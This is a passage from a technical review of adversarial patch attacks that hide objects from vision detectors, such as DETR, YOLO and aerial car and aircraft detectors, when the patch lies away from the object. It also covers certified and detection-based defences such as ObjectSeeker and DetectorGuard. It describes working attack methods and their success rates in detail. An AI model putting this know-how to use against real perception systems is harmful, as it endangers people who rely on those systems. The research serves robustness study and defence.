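Here $x$ is the feature map, $p_q$ is a reference point for query $q$, $\Delta p_{qk}$ is the offset of the $k$-th point from it, and $A_{qk}$ is that point's weight. The network predicts the offsets and weights from the query's own features without comparing the query with the patch's key, so there is no query-key score for Attention-Fool to raise.

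Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*. An attack modelled mainly on Attention-Fool did not effectively reduce Deformable DETR's AP, even with larger patches. They then attacked the offsets. Their loss is the squared distance between each query's points and a chosen target, plus a term that raises the weights of those points. In one version, the patch pulls the points onto itself and carries a pattern that raises the detector's training loss. In another, a source patch sends the points to a second patch, and only the second carries the disruptive pattern.

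Both versions cut AP to 0% with patches that covered less than 0.4% of a 768 × 768 image. The patches were universal, made from 360 training images and tested on 40 others, which is harder than making a patch for each image, as Lovisotto and colleagues did.

Distance seems to matter here too. A query's offsets depend on the features at its own position, so a patch can redirect a distant query only if it already influences that position, either through the convolutional layers or because the query already reads a point near the patch. Alam and colleagues found that several patches spread evenly over the image worked better than the same number placed at random, because every part of the image then had a patch close enough to affect it. Adding target patches also helped, which they attribute to a shorter average distance from each pixel to the nearest target. Later layers could carry the effect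 farther, but versions of the detector with more attention layers were harder to attack.

The 0% AP that Alam and colleagues report is weaker evidence about off-object patches than it seems. They did not keep the patches away from objects, and the scenarios they imagine include a printed T-shirt. A 48-pixel patch can't cover most of the objects in an image, so covering alone does not explain an AP of zero, but some patches probably sat on or beside the objects they hid. The disruptive pattern also raises the whole training loss, so the fall in AP may combine false boxes with missed objects, as with Lee and Kolter's patch. Alam and colleagues do not report the two separately.

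One of their experiments does show an effect across a large distance. The detector MVDeTr combines views from seven cameras filming the same area, and its deformable attention can read points from any camera's view. Patches covering 0.1% of the total area of the seven views reduced its detection accuracy to 0%. The attack also succeeded when the source and target patches were in different cameras' views.

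### Noise over the whole image is a different test

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (August 2026) reported a stronger result against transformer detectors, but they did not use a patch. They changed every pixel by at most 8/255 of the colour range to distort the attention in the encoder. On the 5,000 COCO validation images, mAP fell from 42.1% to 0.97% for DETR with a ResNet-50, and from 56.8% to 1.44% for DINO-Swin-L, a newer detector with deformable attention. Random noise of the same strength lowered mAP only to 39.9% and 56.2%, respectively.

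The attack takes the tokens inside detected objects and pushes their attention toward a scrambled version, such as one spread evenly over the image or one with the ranking reversed, rather than drawing all tokens' attention to a single token. Four kinds of scrambling each brought DETR below 3%. When Jayasundara and colleagues optimised the weights after the softmax instead of the scores before it, the evenly spread version left 7.96% instead of 0.97%, which supports Lovisotto and colleagues' explanation for weak gradients.

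These figures show that the encoder's attention is a weak point in both designs. They don't show whether a patch in the corner could exploit it, because the noise also falls on the objects. The paper's comparison table could confuse readers on this point because it lists Attention-Fool at 21.0% next to whole-image attacks. That figure matches Lovisotto's result for the ResNet-50 model, which started at 53.00% on 100 images, not at 42.1%.

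Networks that are more robust to noise over the whole image can be less robust to patches. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which attention within local windows was less robust than global attention to whole-image noise. In their own tests with corner patches, local windows were much more robust. They suggest that global attention lets a classifier draw on whatever remains intact when noise is everywhere, but in a segmentation network it spreads the damage from one bad region to every pixel.

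### Stickers that DETR withstood

Some tests make DETR look robust. In *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023) blacked out 20% of each photograph in random tiles. DETR scored an mAP of 34.2%, compared with 30.4% for YOLOv5 and 29.9% for Faster R-CNN. With 80% blacked out, all three scored near 1%.

They also pasted "adversarial stickers" into 128 COCO photographs at random sizes and positions. DETR scored 51.2%, between YOLOv5 at 54.8% and Faster R-CNN at 49.5%. They give no scores for the same images without stickers, so the order may just reflect which detector was already better. They report that a sticker that overlapped no object did not affect the other detections. In their example, DETR labelled such a sticker a person with 96% confidence and still found the real objects. Stickers that overlapped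 an object sometimes lowered the accuracy on other objects.

This does not contradict the results of Lovisotto and colleagues. Zou and colleagues describe scaling and placing the stickers, but not optimising them against DETR. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary sticker to produce a key that matches nearly every query, just as white squares and noise in the corner had no effect on YOLOv2.

The method of attack also matters for patches made without access to the network's weights. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports strong suppression on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN but only "substantial" suppression on YOLOS, which is a transformer. That could mean transformers are safer, or that searching by trial and error rarely finds the patterns that capture attention. Classifier tests by Lovisotto and colleagues suggest the second explanation. A random-search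 patch left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, while the best gradient-based patches of the same size left it with 0.1%.

### Current detectors

Newer patch studies rarely isolate the effect of attention. In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that drawing attention from the whole image is wasteful, because background and object features differ too much for one patch to match both. Their patch draws attention mainly from the object regions, in both the encoder and the decoder. The same idea might help an attacker with an off-object patch, but Jayasundara and colleagues describe this patch as sitting on the object.

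*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 detectors against patches made to hide people. With no defence, Deformable DETR and CenterNet had the lowest AP. CenterNet is convolutional, so not all of the most affected models used attention.

Many patch studies use aerial images, but they may offer little further evidence on this question because few test transformer detectors. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a review from September 2026, found transformer detectors in only 4 of the 26 papers that used a specific architecture, compared with 21 for YOLO models. It also notes that YOLOv8 no longer predicts an objectness score, which most aerial attacks were designed to lower.

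The recent YOLO models YOLOv10 and YOLO11 also include attention, in a small block that works on their coarsest feature map, where there are few tokens to compare. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) attacks YOLOv10 with patches that it optimises again after each round of retraining the detector, and finds that retraining restores only part of the lost performance. It tests no detector without attention, so its results don't show whether the attention block makes a difference.

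*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) does include both kinds. It pasted patches made for image classifiers into the COCO validation images and measured mAP.

| Detector | Attention block | No patch | With patch | Share of mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | No | 36.88 | 33.62 | 8.8% |
| YOLOv8 | No | 36.69 | 33.41 | 8.9% |
| YOLOv9 | No | 51.87 | 47.49 | 8.4% |
| YOLOv10 | Yes | 38.22 | 35.20 | 7.9% |
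| YOLO11 | Yes | 45.66 | 41.51 | 9.1% |

The losses are nearly identical with or without attention. Nobody optimised these patches for the detectors, so the table, like the sticker test, mostly measures how well each detector works when a strange object is present. A patch designed to target the attention block in YOLO11 could do far more damage, or it could do little, because the block is a small part of a mostly convolutional network.

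## What happens when the patch lies on the ground beside the object?

Most of the patches described so far existed only as pixels pasted into a photograph. Lee and Kolter showed a printed patch to a webcam, but they gave no counts. The clearest measurements of an off-object patch in front of a real camera come from strips of printed pattern laid on the road around parked cars.

Such strips are close-patches, so they should reduce the detector's performance somewhat. Experiments need to measure how large the drop is and how much of it remains when the strips are printed and viewed in sunlight by a camera 40 metres up.

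### Three strips around a car

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trained YOLOv3 to find cars in overhead photographs. They then attacked it on a side street photographed from the tenth floor of a building and in a car park photographed from a drone at 60 metres. They compared a single sheet on the car's roof with three long strips on the ground, arranged around three sides of the car. Both designs lower the highest objectness score in the image, as in Thys and colleagues' attack on pedestrians.

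The researchers optimised the side-street patches on 780 photographs of that street and tested them on 63 others, so the patches were never tested in a new location. They did not try the strips in the car park, where the cars stood so close together that the strips would have covered neighbouring cars.

For the edited images, Du and colleagues measured the average objectness reduction rate. In simplified form, for $n$ detected cars,

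$$\text{AORR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\tilde{s}_i}{s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the objectness score of car $i$ without the patch and $\tilde{s}_i$ is its score with the patch. A car that falls from 0.9 to 0.3 contributes 0.67. The average includes only cars that scored at least 0.5 without a patch. With the detection threshold set close to zero, $\tilde{s}_i$ is the score of the highest-scoring box that still overlaps the car's original box well enough, so the measure follows a car even after it has dropped out of the normal output. The measure is the average fraction of score lost, not the share of cars hidden. An average of 0.8 could mean that every car lost 80% of its score, or that four cars in five lost everything and the fifth lost nothing.

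The table gives this measure for the side street, on ordinary test photographs and on photographs with simulated rain, snow, fog or other changes.

| Patch | Ordinary photographs | Simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, optimised | 0.712 | 0.615 |
| Roof, random pattern | 0.290 | 0.303 |
| Strips, optimised | 0.814 | 0.706 |
| Strips, random pattern | 0.220 | 0.291 |

In edited images, the strips worked better than the roof patch, even though they didn't cover the car. Even random strips cut objectness by 22%, whereas Saha and colleagues' white and noisy squares in the corner of an image barely changed YOLOv2's mAP. Objectness and mAP are different measures, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that clutter right next to a car hurts detection by itself, while clutter far away mostly doesn't.

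The comparison with the roof patch slightly favours the three strips, which together cover about 1.9 square metres, while the roof sheet covers 1.0.

The edits may also have let the strips touch the car. To imitate careless placement, Du and colleagues rotated each pasted pattern by up to 20 degrees around the centre of the car's box, in both training and testing. At 20 degrees, the end of a 3.2-metre strip swings inwards by about half a metre. Unless the strips lay well clear of the car, some would have overlapped its corners.

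### The advantage disappears on film

Du and colleagues then printed both designs and filmed them. They could not compare the same frame with and without a patch, so they used a second measure, the objectness score ratio. This is the car's average objectness over all frames with the patch, divided by the average over all frames without the patch. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

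They filmed the strips around a grey car and a white car, both parked in sunlight on the side street. The table compares the strips with the roof patch on the same cars under the same conditions.

| Car | Ratio with roof patch | Ratio with strips |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| White | 0.285 | 0.748 |

Subtracting each ratio from 1 gives a reduction in objectness that is roughly comparable with the results from the edited images. The roof patch lowered objectness by about 75% on the grey car and 72% on the white one, compared with 71% in the edited images, so it was no less effective as a real object. The strips lowered objectness by 57% and 25%, compared with 81% in the edited images.

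The 25% for the white car is close to the 22% that random strips achieved in edited images. Du and colleagues did not film random strips, so we can't tell how much the optimised pattern contributed to that result.

It is also unclear how often the strips hid a car. In one published pair of frames, a car's score drops from 0.914 to 0.288 with the strips in place, a larger drop than either car's average. If both cars scored about 0.9 without strips, the white car's average with them would be about 0.67, above the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used to detect cars, and the grey car's would be about 0.39. They defined a measure that would settle this, the share of frames in which the car is still detected relative to the share without a patch, but plotted it only for roof patches.

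The video shows only two cars, and successive frames of a parked car are nearly identical, so even thousands of them provide little evidence about a third car or another street. Results can also vary widely between places. On the white car in sunlight, the roof patch's ratio was 0.285 in the side street and 0.746 in the car park, a difference as large as that between the roof patch and the strips on the same car. The roof patch beat the strips on both cars, which is some evidence that it works better, but that comparison comes from one street in one kind of light.

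### Why the strips might weaken

The roof patch kept its full strength, so the problem must be specific to the strips, not a general effect of printing and filming.

Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on the pattern's exact position relative to the car. In an edited image, a program sets this position exactly. On a real street, small placement errors, a changed viewpoint or a partly blocked view can disturb the alignment. They add that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. Both cars were parked, so movement cannot explain these results, but alignment could.

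The strips are also very thin. If a car 4.5 metres long spans 45 pixels in the image the detector receives, a strip 20 centimetres wide is two pixels across, and the roof sheet is 8 by 12 pixels. A digital edit places those two pixels exactly, but a camera lens blends them with the asphalt on one side and the car on the other.

Sunlight may have weakened the strips more than the roof patch, because a car in direct sun can cast a shadow across the strips on one side but not on its own roof. The simulated weather included brighter and darker images but, as Woo and Lee acknowledge, no moving shadows. The filming angle may also have weakened the strips, since a camera on a balcony probably does not look straight down, and the car would then block part of the ground behind it.

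If the edited strips sometimes overlapped the cars, the edits also made non-touching strips look more effective than they are. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Filming the strips in shade, and again after moving them ten centimetres, would help distinguish two of the explanations.

### The same street again

Woo and Lee repeated the edited-image comparison in 2026 with the same street, patch sizes and loss. They added a version with strips along only the two long sides of the car, and reported mAP as well as the objectness measure.

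| Patch | Objectness reduction | mAP | mAP with a random pattern instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.22% | – |
| Roof | 72.59% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| Three strips | 85.51% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| Two side strips | 67.43% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

The objectness figures are close to those of Du and colleagues. Removing one of the three strips eliminated the entire advantage over the roof patch, even though the remaining two cover more area than that patch.

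The roof patch is slightly stronger than the three strips by mAP, but Du and colleagues' own precision-recall curves favoured the strips. The 1.5-point difference in mAP therefore probably means little, especially since both attacks leave the detector nearly useless.

Strips with random patterns lowered objectness by only 21% but cut mAP by about half, from 56.22% to 27.28%. Misplaced boxes and false boxes on the strips could both contribute, because they lower mAP without affecting the objectness measure. More than half of the fall in mAP with optimised strips also occurs with random ones.

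The two measures also give opposite results for training with simulated weather. Woo and Lee conclude that it does not help, and they describe the mAP results as consistent with the objectness results. In their table, the patches trained with simulated weather do reduce objectness less in all six comparisons, but they also leave a lower mAP in all six, so an attacker who wanted to lower mAP would conclude that the training helps.

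Woo and Lee's paper also contains a table of filmed results in which the roof patch beats the strips, but those results come from Du and colleagues' 2021 test. The caption credits Du and colleagues, every ratio matches theirs to three decimal places, and the frame totals are the same (5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park). The paper's text describes the filming as if it were part of the new study. Its abstract gives the roof patch a ratio of 0.197 to 0.343, which covers only the side street. In the car park, the ratio ranged from 0.208 to 0.746. The 2021 test, which used two cars, is therefore the only filmed test of strips around real cars.

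### An aircraft parked on its own background

The Contextual Background Attack, from *CBA*, extends the idea from strips to the whole background. Its pattern fills a square around an aircraft, up to the aircraft's outline. The method first extracts the silhouette of a model aircraft from a photograph. The optimisation can then change only the pixels of the square that lie outside the silhouette. The attacker prints the pattern and puts the aircraft on top.

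The researchers trained the pattern by pasting the whole square, including its picture of the model aircraft, beside the real aircraft in each training photograph. They did not paste the pattern around the real aircraft because aircraft differ in shape, and a pattern cut to fit one would cover parts of another. The loss is the average objectness of everything the detector finds, on the patch or off it, plus a term that keeps the pattern smooth. Lowering this loss pushes the pattern to hide both the aircraft it surrounds and the ones next to it.

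The main competing patch in the tests was the version from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) that lies next to the aircraft. According to that paper's abstract, the patch works from outside the target against all targets of the same class and is robust in the physical world.

The next table compares the two on six detectors, each attacked with a patch made on that detector. The first two columns give AP in edited images, counting the detector's own clean detections as 100%. The last three give the detector's average confidence in 18 model aircraft in front of a camera, with any confidence below 0.2 counted as zero.

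| Detector | AP, background attack | AP, rival beside target | Models, no patch | Models, background attack | Models, rival beside target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 62.6% | 20.7% | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.771 |
| YOLOv3 | 75.4% | 64.5% | 0.897 | 0.014 | 0.774 |
| YOLOv5n | 50.8% | 39.4% | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.764 |
| SSD | 39.7% | 44.6% | 0.996 | 0.000 | 0.929 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.8% | 30.3% | 0.996 | 0.264 | 0.968 |
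| Swin Transformer | 60.4% | 57.9% | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.889 |

As with the cars, the edited images gave the wrong ranking of the two attacks. In those images, the rival attack was stronger on four of these six detectors and on eight of all ten tested. In front of the camera, it hardly lowered the detectors' confidence, while the background attack made three of the six miss every aircraft and cut the average confidence of two more to below 0.03.

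This time, however, the surrounding patch worked better in the camera tests than in the edited ones, probably because the edited tests kept the training arrangement, with the patch beside the aircraft, while the camera tests put the aircraft on top of the patch. A pattern that lines up with the outline and touches it on every side seems to work far better than the same pattern a short distance away. Position alone is not enough, though. The rival's patches barely affected the detector even when the researchers gave them the same size and location as their own, which rules out simple clutter as the explanation.

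The camera tests were physical only in a limited sense. They used 1:400 scale model aircraft, so a 40-metre airliner was 10 centimetres long, and the backgrounds were printed on an office printer. The tests include the losses from printing a pattern and photographing it, and the attack still hid every aircraft when the researchers changed the lighting and the viewing angle. They don't include haze, weather, real shadows or the distance to a drone. Du and colleagues tested their strips in real outdoor conditions, where the strips had less effect. Nobody has shown that the background attack would do better on a real apron.

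A patch on the ground beside an aircraft can still be inside its bounding box, because an aircraft is roughly a cross and the box contains a lot of empty ground between the wings and the tail. The printed background covers that ground, so it is an over-patch in the classification that Xiang and colleagues use for provable defences, even though it leaves the whole aircraft visible. It can disrupt the detector from inside the box, where it would be part of the input even to R-CNN, which crops each region out of the image.

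### Patches made on one detector and used on another

*CBA* reports that, in tests with model aircraft, its backgrounds also worked on detectors they were not made for. A background made on YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors, including YOLOv2, RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN. Among the 16 other detectors in the detailed comparison, Mask R-CNN had the highest average confidence, at 0.208. Average confidence fell to 0.029 for Swin Transformer, which uses attention within local windows and was the hardest to attack in edited images.

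YOLOv5n was one of the best networks to start from, so its results overstate how well the method works in general. A patch made on YOLOv2 left YOLOv3 with an average confidence of 0.879, against 0.897 with no patch. One made on the detector FoveaBox left the largest YOLOv5 network at 0.842, against 0.909. The researchers suggest that training on a weak detector such as YOLOv2 produces a patch only good enough to fool that detector. An attacker with no access to the target would have to guess which network to start from, and the full grid of results shows that a wrong guess can leave a patch with almost no effect.

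### Signboards and smaller backgrounds

Ground patches suit stop signs less well, because the ground beneath a sign is usually far from it in the camera's view. In 2019, Huang, Kong and Lam put the pattern on a border around the sign in *Attacking Object Detectors Without Changing the Target Object* and on a separate signboard below the sign in *Adversarial Signboard against Object Detector*. The geometry is simpler than for a car on a road, because a border or board mounted with the sign faces the same way and, as the camera approaches, grows in the image at the same rate. The relative size and position of the pattern and the sign therefore stay nearly constant, which may not have been true for the strips.

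Li and colleagues (2025) later studied the opposite problem of how much ground a background patch needs. According to Woo and Lee, their patch for aerial detectors balances strength against area by searching for Pareto-efficient solutions, meaning patterns for which no other is both smaller and at least as strong. This addresses a weakness in the comparisons above, where three strips beat one roof sheet in edited images but covered almost twice the area, and two strips did not beat it. A curve of strength against area for each placement would show whether the ground beside a car is a better place for a patch or only has more room for one.

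## Which defences reach a patch that is not on the object?

A defence that examines only the pixels inside an object's box cannot find a poster in the corner of the image, and after a successful hiding attack it may have no box to examine. Defences that retrain the detector can have the same weakness. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors on images with patches placed at random points inside objects' boxes. The random placement stops the detector from using the patch to locate the object. But every strong patch in the training images lies on an object, so the training may do little against a patch on a wall or the road.

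However, the distance between the patch and the object also helps the defender. Blacking out a corner patch doesn't cover any of the pedestrian, as blacking out a patch on the chest would. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

Saha and colleagues used a gradient penalty and out-of-context training, which reduced the damage from a corner patch but did not guarantee protection. Two later defences do give guarantees. ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, blacks out large parts of the image in turn, and DetectorGuard checks the detector's output against the output of a second network, which a distant patch cannot influence.

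### Blacking out one side of the image at a time

ObjectSeeker draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on what remains, then does the same with the other side. This gives 120 masked images, and the detector also runs once on the original.

In a 620 × 620 pixel image, the lines are 20 pixels apart. Suppose a 62 × 62 pixel patch, 1% of the image, sits in the top-left corner. Blacking out everything left of the vertical line at 80 pixels removes the whole patch, and so does blacking out everything above the horizontal line at 80 pixels. Any pedestrian whose box does not overlap the 80 × 80 pixel square in that corner remains whole in at least one of the two masked images.

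At least one line runs through any gap between patch and object that is wider than the spacing of the lines, about 3% of the image. A far-patch leaves a gap of more than 10%, enough for three lines. So some mask always removes the patch without touching the object's box, and ObjectSeeker doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position. It also doesn't matter how far information travels inside the detector, because even global attention cannot spread a signal from pixels that have been masked out.

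The masked images produce many boxes for the same object, some around only part of it, so ObjectSeeker has to merge them. If more than 60% of the area of a box from a masked image lies inside a box with the same label from the original image, ObjectSeeker drops the masked box as a duplicate. In an ordinary photograph, this removes most of the masked boxes, and the output is close to the detector's usual one. If a patch has hidden a pedestrian in the original image, there is no original box to match, so ObjectSeeker keeps the masked boxes. It groups those that overlap heavily and outputs one box enclosing each group.

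An attacker who knows all this could try to plant a false box in the original image so that ObjectSeeker drops the good masked box. But the planted box would have to carry the same label and cover most of the good box, so it would also cover part of the pedestrian. If $b_m$ is the masked box, $b_{gt}$ the pedestrian's true box and $b$ the planted box, the share of the true box that $b$ covers is more than

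$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

Here $|b|$ is the area of a box $b$, and $|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|$ is the area of the masked box that lies outside the true one. Suppose the true box has 4,000 pixels and the masked box has 3,800, with 200 of them outside the true box. Then the planted box must cover more than (2,280 − 200)/4,000, or 52%, of the pedestrian, so the attacker has replaced one "person" box on the pedestrian with another.

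This bound makes certification possible. The certifier takes a photograph, an object's true box and a patch size. For every position the patch may occupy, it searches for a mask that covers the whole patch and still lets the detector find a box for which the bound is above zero. ObjectSeeker certifies the object only if the certifier finds such a mask for every position. The certifier never has to compute a patch, because once the mask covers the patch, the masked image is the same whatever the patch's pattern.

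### A second network with a narrow view

*DetectorGuard* takes its normal output from an ordinary detector and adds a checker, built from an image classifier in which each feature depends on only 33 × 33 pixels. In a 416-pixel image, the checker computes a 48 × 48 grid of features. A patch 32 pixels wide can corrupt at most an 8 × 8 block of them, less than 3% of the grid.

The checker slides a window of 8 × 8 features across the grid and adds up the evidence for each object class in each window. It sets negative evidence to zero, so the worst an attacker can do is erase the evidence from the corrupted features. This produces a map of where objects seem to be, without class labels. *DetectorGuard* outputs the ordinary detector's boxes if they cover each of these areas, and raises an alarm if a large cluster has no box. A patch therefore has to fool both networks to hide a pedestrian.

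When the detector reports an object that the checker missed, *DetectorGuard* keeps the detector's result. This matters because narrow-view networks are less accurate. Saha and colleagues' YOLOv2 with narrow filters lost more than 16 points of mAP, while *DetectorGuard* loses less than one.

The drawback is a weak guarantee. Even with an imaginary detector that is perfect on clean images, *DetectorGuard* could certify only 28.6% of Pascal VOC objects against a distant patch. At the required distance of eight grid positions, no window can contain features from both the patch and the object, so the attacker cannot influence the windows that contain the object's features. The low figure must therefore come from the checker, which often fails to find the object even in a clean image.

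### How many objects get a guarantee

Xiang and colleagues measure certified recall, the share of real objects that a defence provably still detects, no matter what the patch contains. The table gives their results for a Mask R-CNN detector built on the Swin Transformer, against one square patch covering 1% of the image.

| Dataset | Defence | AP without attack | Certified, far-patch | Certified, close-patch | Certified, over-patch |
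|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | None | 93.9% | – | – | – |
| | ObjectSeeker | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| | ObjectSeeker, any label | 92.9% | 70.8% | 58.0% | 26.9% |
| | DetectorGuard, any label | 92.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| COCO | None | 69.6% | – | – | – |
| | ObjectSeeker | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| | ObjectSeeker, any label | 69.2% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| | DetectorGuard, any label | 69.2% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

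ObjectSeeker can guarantee that the box has the right label, but *DetectorGuard* cannot, so the "any label" rows are the fair comparison. *DetectorGuard* also counts an alarm as a success. An alarm is useful in a car that can hand control back to its driver, but this version raised false alarms on 3.6% of clean VOC photographs and 1.4% of clean COCO photographs.

Certified recall is a guaranteed minimum, not a measured attack rate. The 68.0% figure means that for 68 objects in 100, no pattern in a far-patch of that size can hide the object from ObjectSeeker. The other 32 are not necessarily easy to hide. Xiang and colleagues set the detector to find 80% of VOC objects without any attack, so about 20 of the 32 would probably be missed even without a patch. For the rest, the certifier failed to find a suitable mask for at least one patch position, but there may be no pattern that works there.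 The guarantee also covers patches with any pixel values, including colours that no printer could reproduce.

An experiment like Saha and colleagues' gives a lower bound on the true risk, because it finds one pattern that does damage and a better attacker could only do more. The other kind of figure gives an upper bound, so the two are not comparable.

The COCO figures are lower partly because COCO objects are small. Almost half of them (47.2%) cover less of the image than the patch does, compared with 9.7% in VOC. Xiang and colleagues also set the detector to find only 60% of COCO objects even without an attack.

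Making the patch bigger helps the attacker little when it cannot touch the object. With the detector YOLOR on VOC, certified recall for far-patches and close-patches barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, while recall for over-patches fell steadily. Shape made almost no difference either. Certified recall for far-patches stayed between 58.8% and 58.9% as the patch's shape varied from a square to a rectangle 16 times as long as it is wide, the proportions of Du and colleagues' ground strips.

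### Where ObjectSeeker's guarantee stops

The first limit is that the guarantee covers only one patch. Du and colleagues put three strips on the ground, and no single line separates all three from the car, so any mask that removes them all also removes the car.

Xiang and colleagues tried to extend the method to two patches by combining masks in pairs. For two patches each covering 0.5% of the image, YOLOR's certified recall was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches. These figures are estimates rather than guarantees, because the test used 200 photographs and checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions. Pairs of masks would still not be enough for the car, because each of the three strips needs its own mask.

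Later researchers have tested ObjectSeeker outside its one-patch limit. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker's performance degraded significantly in tests where most images contained several patches. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues covered the whole scene with an optimised texture. In simulation, this reduced YOLOv5s's recall for people by 43 points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker. This doesn't contradict the certificates, because a texture across the whole background leaves no clean side of the image for ObjectSeeker to keep.

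The guarantee is also lenient, because an object counts as detected if any box with the right label overlaps the true box at all, even if that box covers the entire image. On KITTI's street photographs, YOLOR was set to find 80% of objects without an attack, but its certified recall against far-patches was 82.3%, because the 80% counts only boxes with an IoU above 0.5.

Xiang and colleagues built a stricter variant that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against far-patches. With the Swin-based detector, certified recall on VOC dropped from 68.0% to 34.9%. With YOLOR, it dropped less, from 58.9% to 48.3%. The lenient rule may be good enough for a car that only has to detect a person ahead, but a robot steering between obstacles needs their boundaries. Neither version limits false boxes, so an attacker could still fill the image with objects that are not there.

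ObjectSeeker also needs much more computation, because with 30 lines in each direction it runs the detector 121 times on every image. With 10 lines in each direction and images reduced from 1,280 to 640 pixels, it took about 40 milliseconds per image on eight graphics processors, fast enough for 25 frames a second. Reducing the images to 640 pixels lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but reducing them to 320 pixels lowered it to 41.2%. *DetectorGuard* needs only about twice the detector's normal computation, and it gives the better guarantee if the budget is below about 20 times that amount.

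### Using the scene to spot the attack

Saha and colleagues made YOLOv2 more robust by training it to rely less on context. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses context to flag possible attacks. For example, if a detector reports a speed limit sign in a scene with a stop line and a zebra crossing, the label doesn't fit and may be the result of an attack.

Their system works on the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes. It connects each region to other regions on the same object, to other objects, to the background and to the whole scene. A small network learns how much these connections should change the region's features. The region's context profile consists of its own features and a record of how the connections changed them.

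Li and colleagues then trained an auto-encoder for each class. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, so one trained on stop sign profiles rebuilds them well and other profiles badly. At test time, the system passes each region's profile to the auto-encoder for the class that Faster R-CNN reported, and raises an alarm if the rebuilding error is large. The system can catch hidden objects because "background" has an auto-encoder too.

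For hiding attacks using digital noise, the area under the ROC curve was 0.981 on VOC and 0.984 on COCO. This area is the probability that an attacked region gets a larger error than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. An earlier method that doesn't use context scored 0.620 and 0.682. But a version with only the region's own features already reached 0.976 on both datasets, so the explicit relationships between regions added very little. Faster R-CNN's features already carry some context. The relationships mattered more for altered stop signs. With false alarms on 0.1% of clean regions, the full system caught 54% of the signs, against 33% without the relationships.

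None of these tests used an off-object patch. Li and colleagues kept the digital noise inside the object's true box and the simulated stickers on its surface, so the surrounding scene was always unaltered. A corner patch changes the evidence the system relies on and may change the profiles of many regions at once. In one of their examples, an attack that made Faster R-CNN mislabel a horse also led the system to raise an alarm about the person next to it, which hints at this problem.

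A second gap is that the system has no profile to check if a hidden pedestrian has no proposed region. Li and colleagues assumed that no attack on the region proposal stage existed, and they found that a hidden object lacked a proposed region in less than 1% of cases. But *DPatch* had already reported in 2018 that the proposed regions gathered around its patch.

### Recent defences that search for the patch

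Other defences detect the patch and then raise an alarm or remove it. These could work however far the patch is from the object, since its pixels are unusual wherever it lies. Removing an off-object patch should also be easier, because the patch does not cover the object. But these defences have mostly been tested on patches placed on people.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) examines the output of a detector's first convolution layer. At each of 20 thresholds, it marks the positions with the strongest activations, counts the clusters of marked positions and measures how spread out they are. A small network then uses these numbers to decide whether the image contains a patch. Adapting a patch to stay below one threshold is easier for an attacker than making it look normal at all 20.

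In their tests on detectors, Byrd Victorica and colleagues scaled each patch to 20% of the object's box and put it in the centre. When the patch hid something, their method classified images as attacked or clean with 90.15% accuracy on the Inria pedestrian photographs and 86.13% on VOC. ObjectSeeker, converted into an alarm for the comparison, reached 67.42% and 57.61%.

The same paper has indirect evidence that position matters little. In tests on an image classifier with randomly placed patches, accuracy was 96.66%. The method would plausibly also notice a corner patch aimed at a detector, but nobody has tested this. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also let an attacker optimise patches to avoid the alarm, and those patches lost their ability to hide people faster than the alarm lost its ability to detect the patches. Saha and colleagues' patch-finding network did much worse in a similar test.

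Locating a patch accurately doesn't always let the detector find the hidden objects again. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that one defence, NAPGuard, located patches best, while another, NutNet, did the most to reduce the attacks' success. It also found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though defences with complex or random components held up relatively well. *DisPatch* tries to restore the image by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace the patch with harmless content. Its tests of hiding attacks also use the Inria photographs.

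Two other recent defences assume less about the patch's position, but neither protects detectors. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) defends classifiers against a patch of unknown size anywhere in the image. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) protects models that use camera images and written instructions to control robots, by changing the models' internal features while they run.

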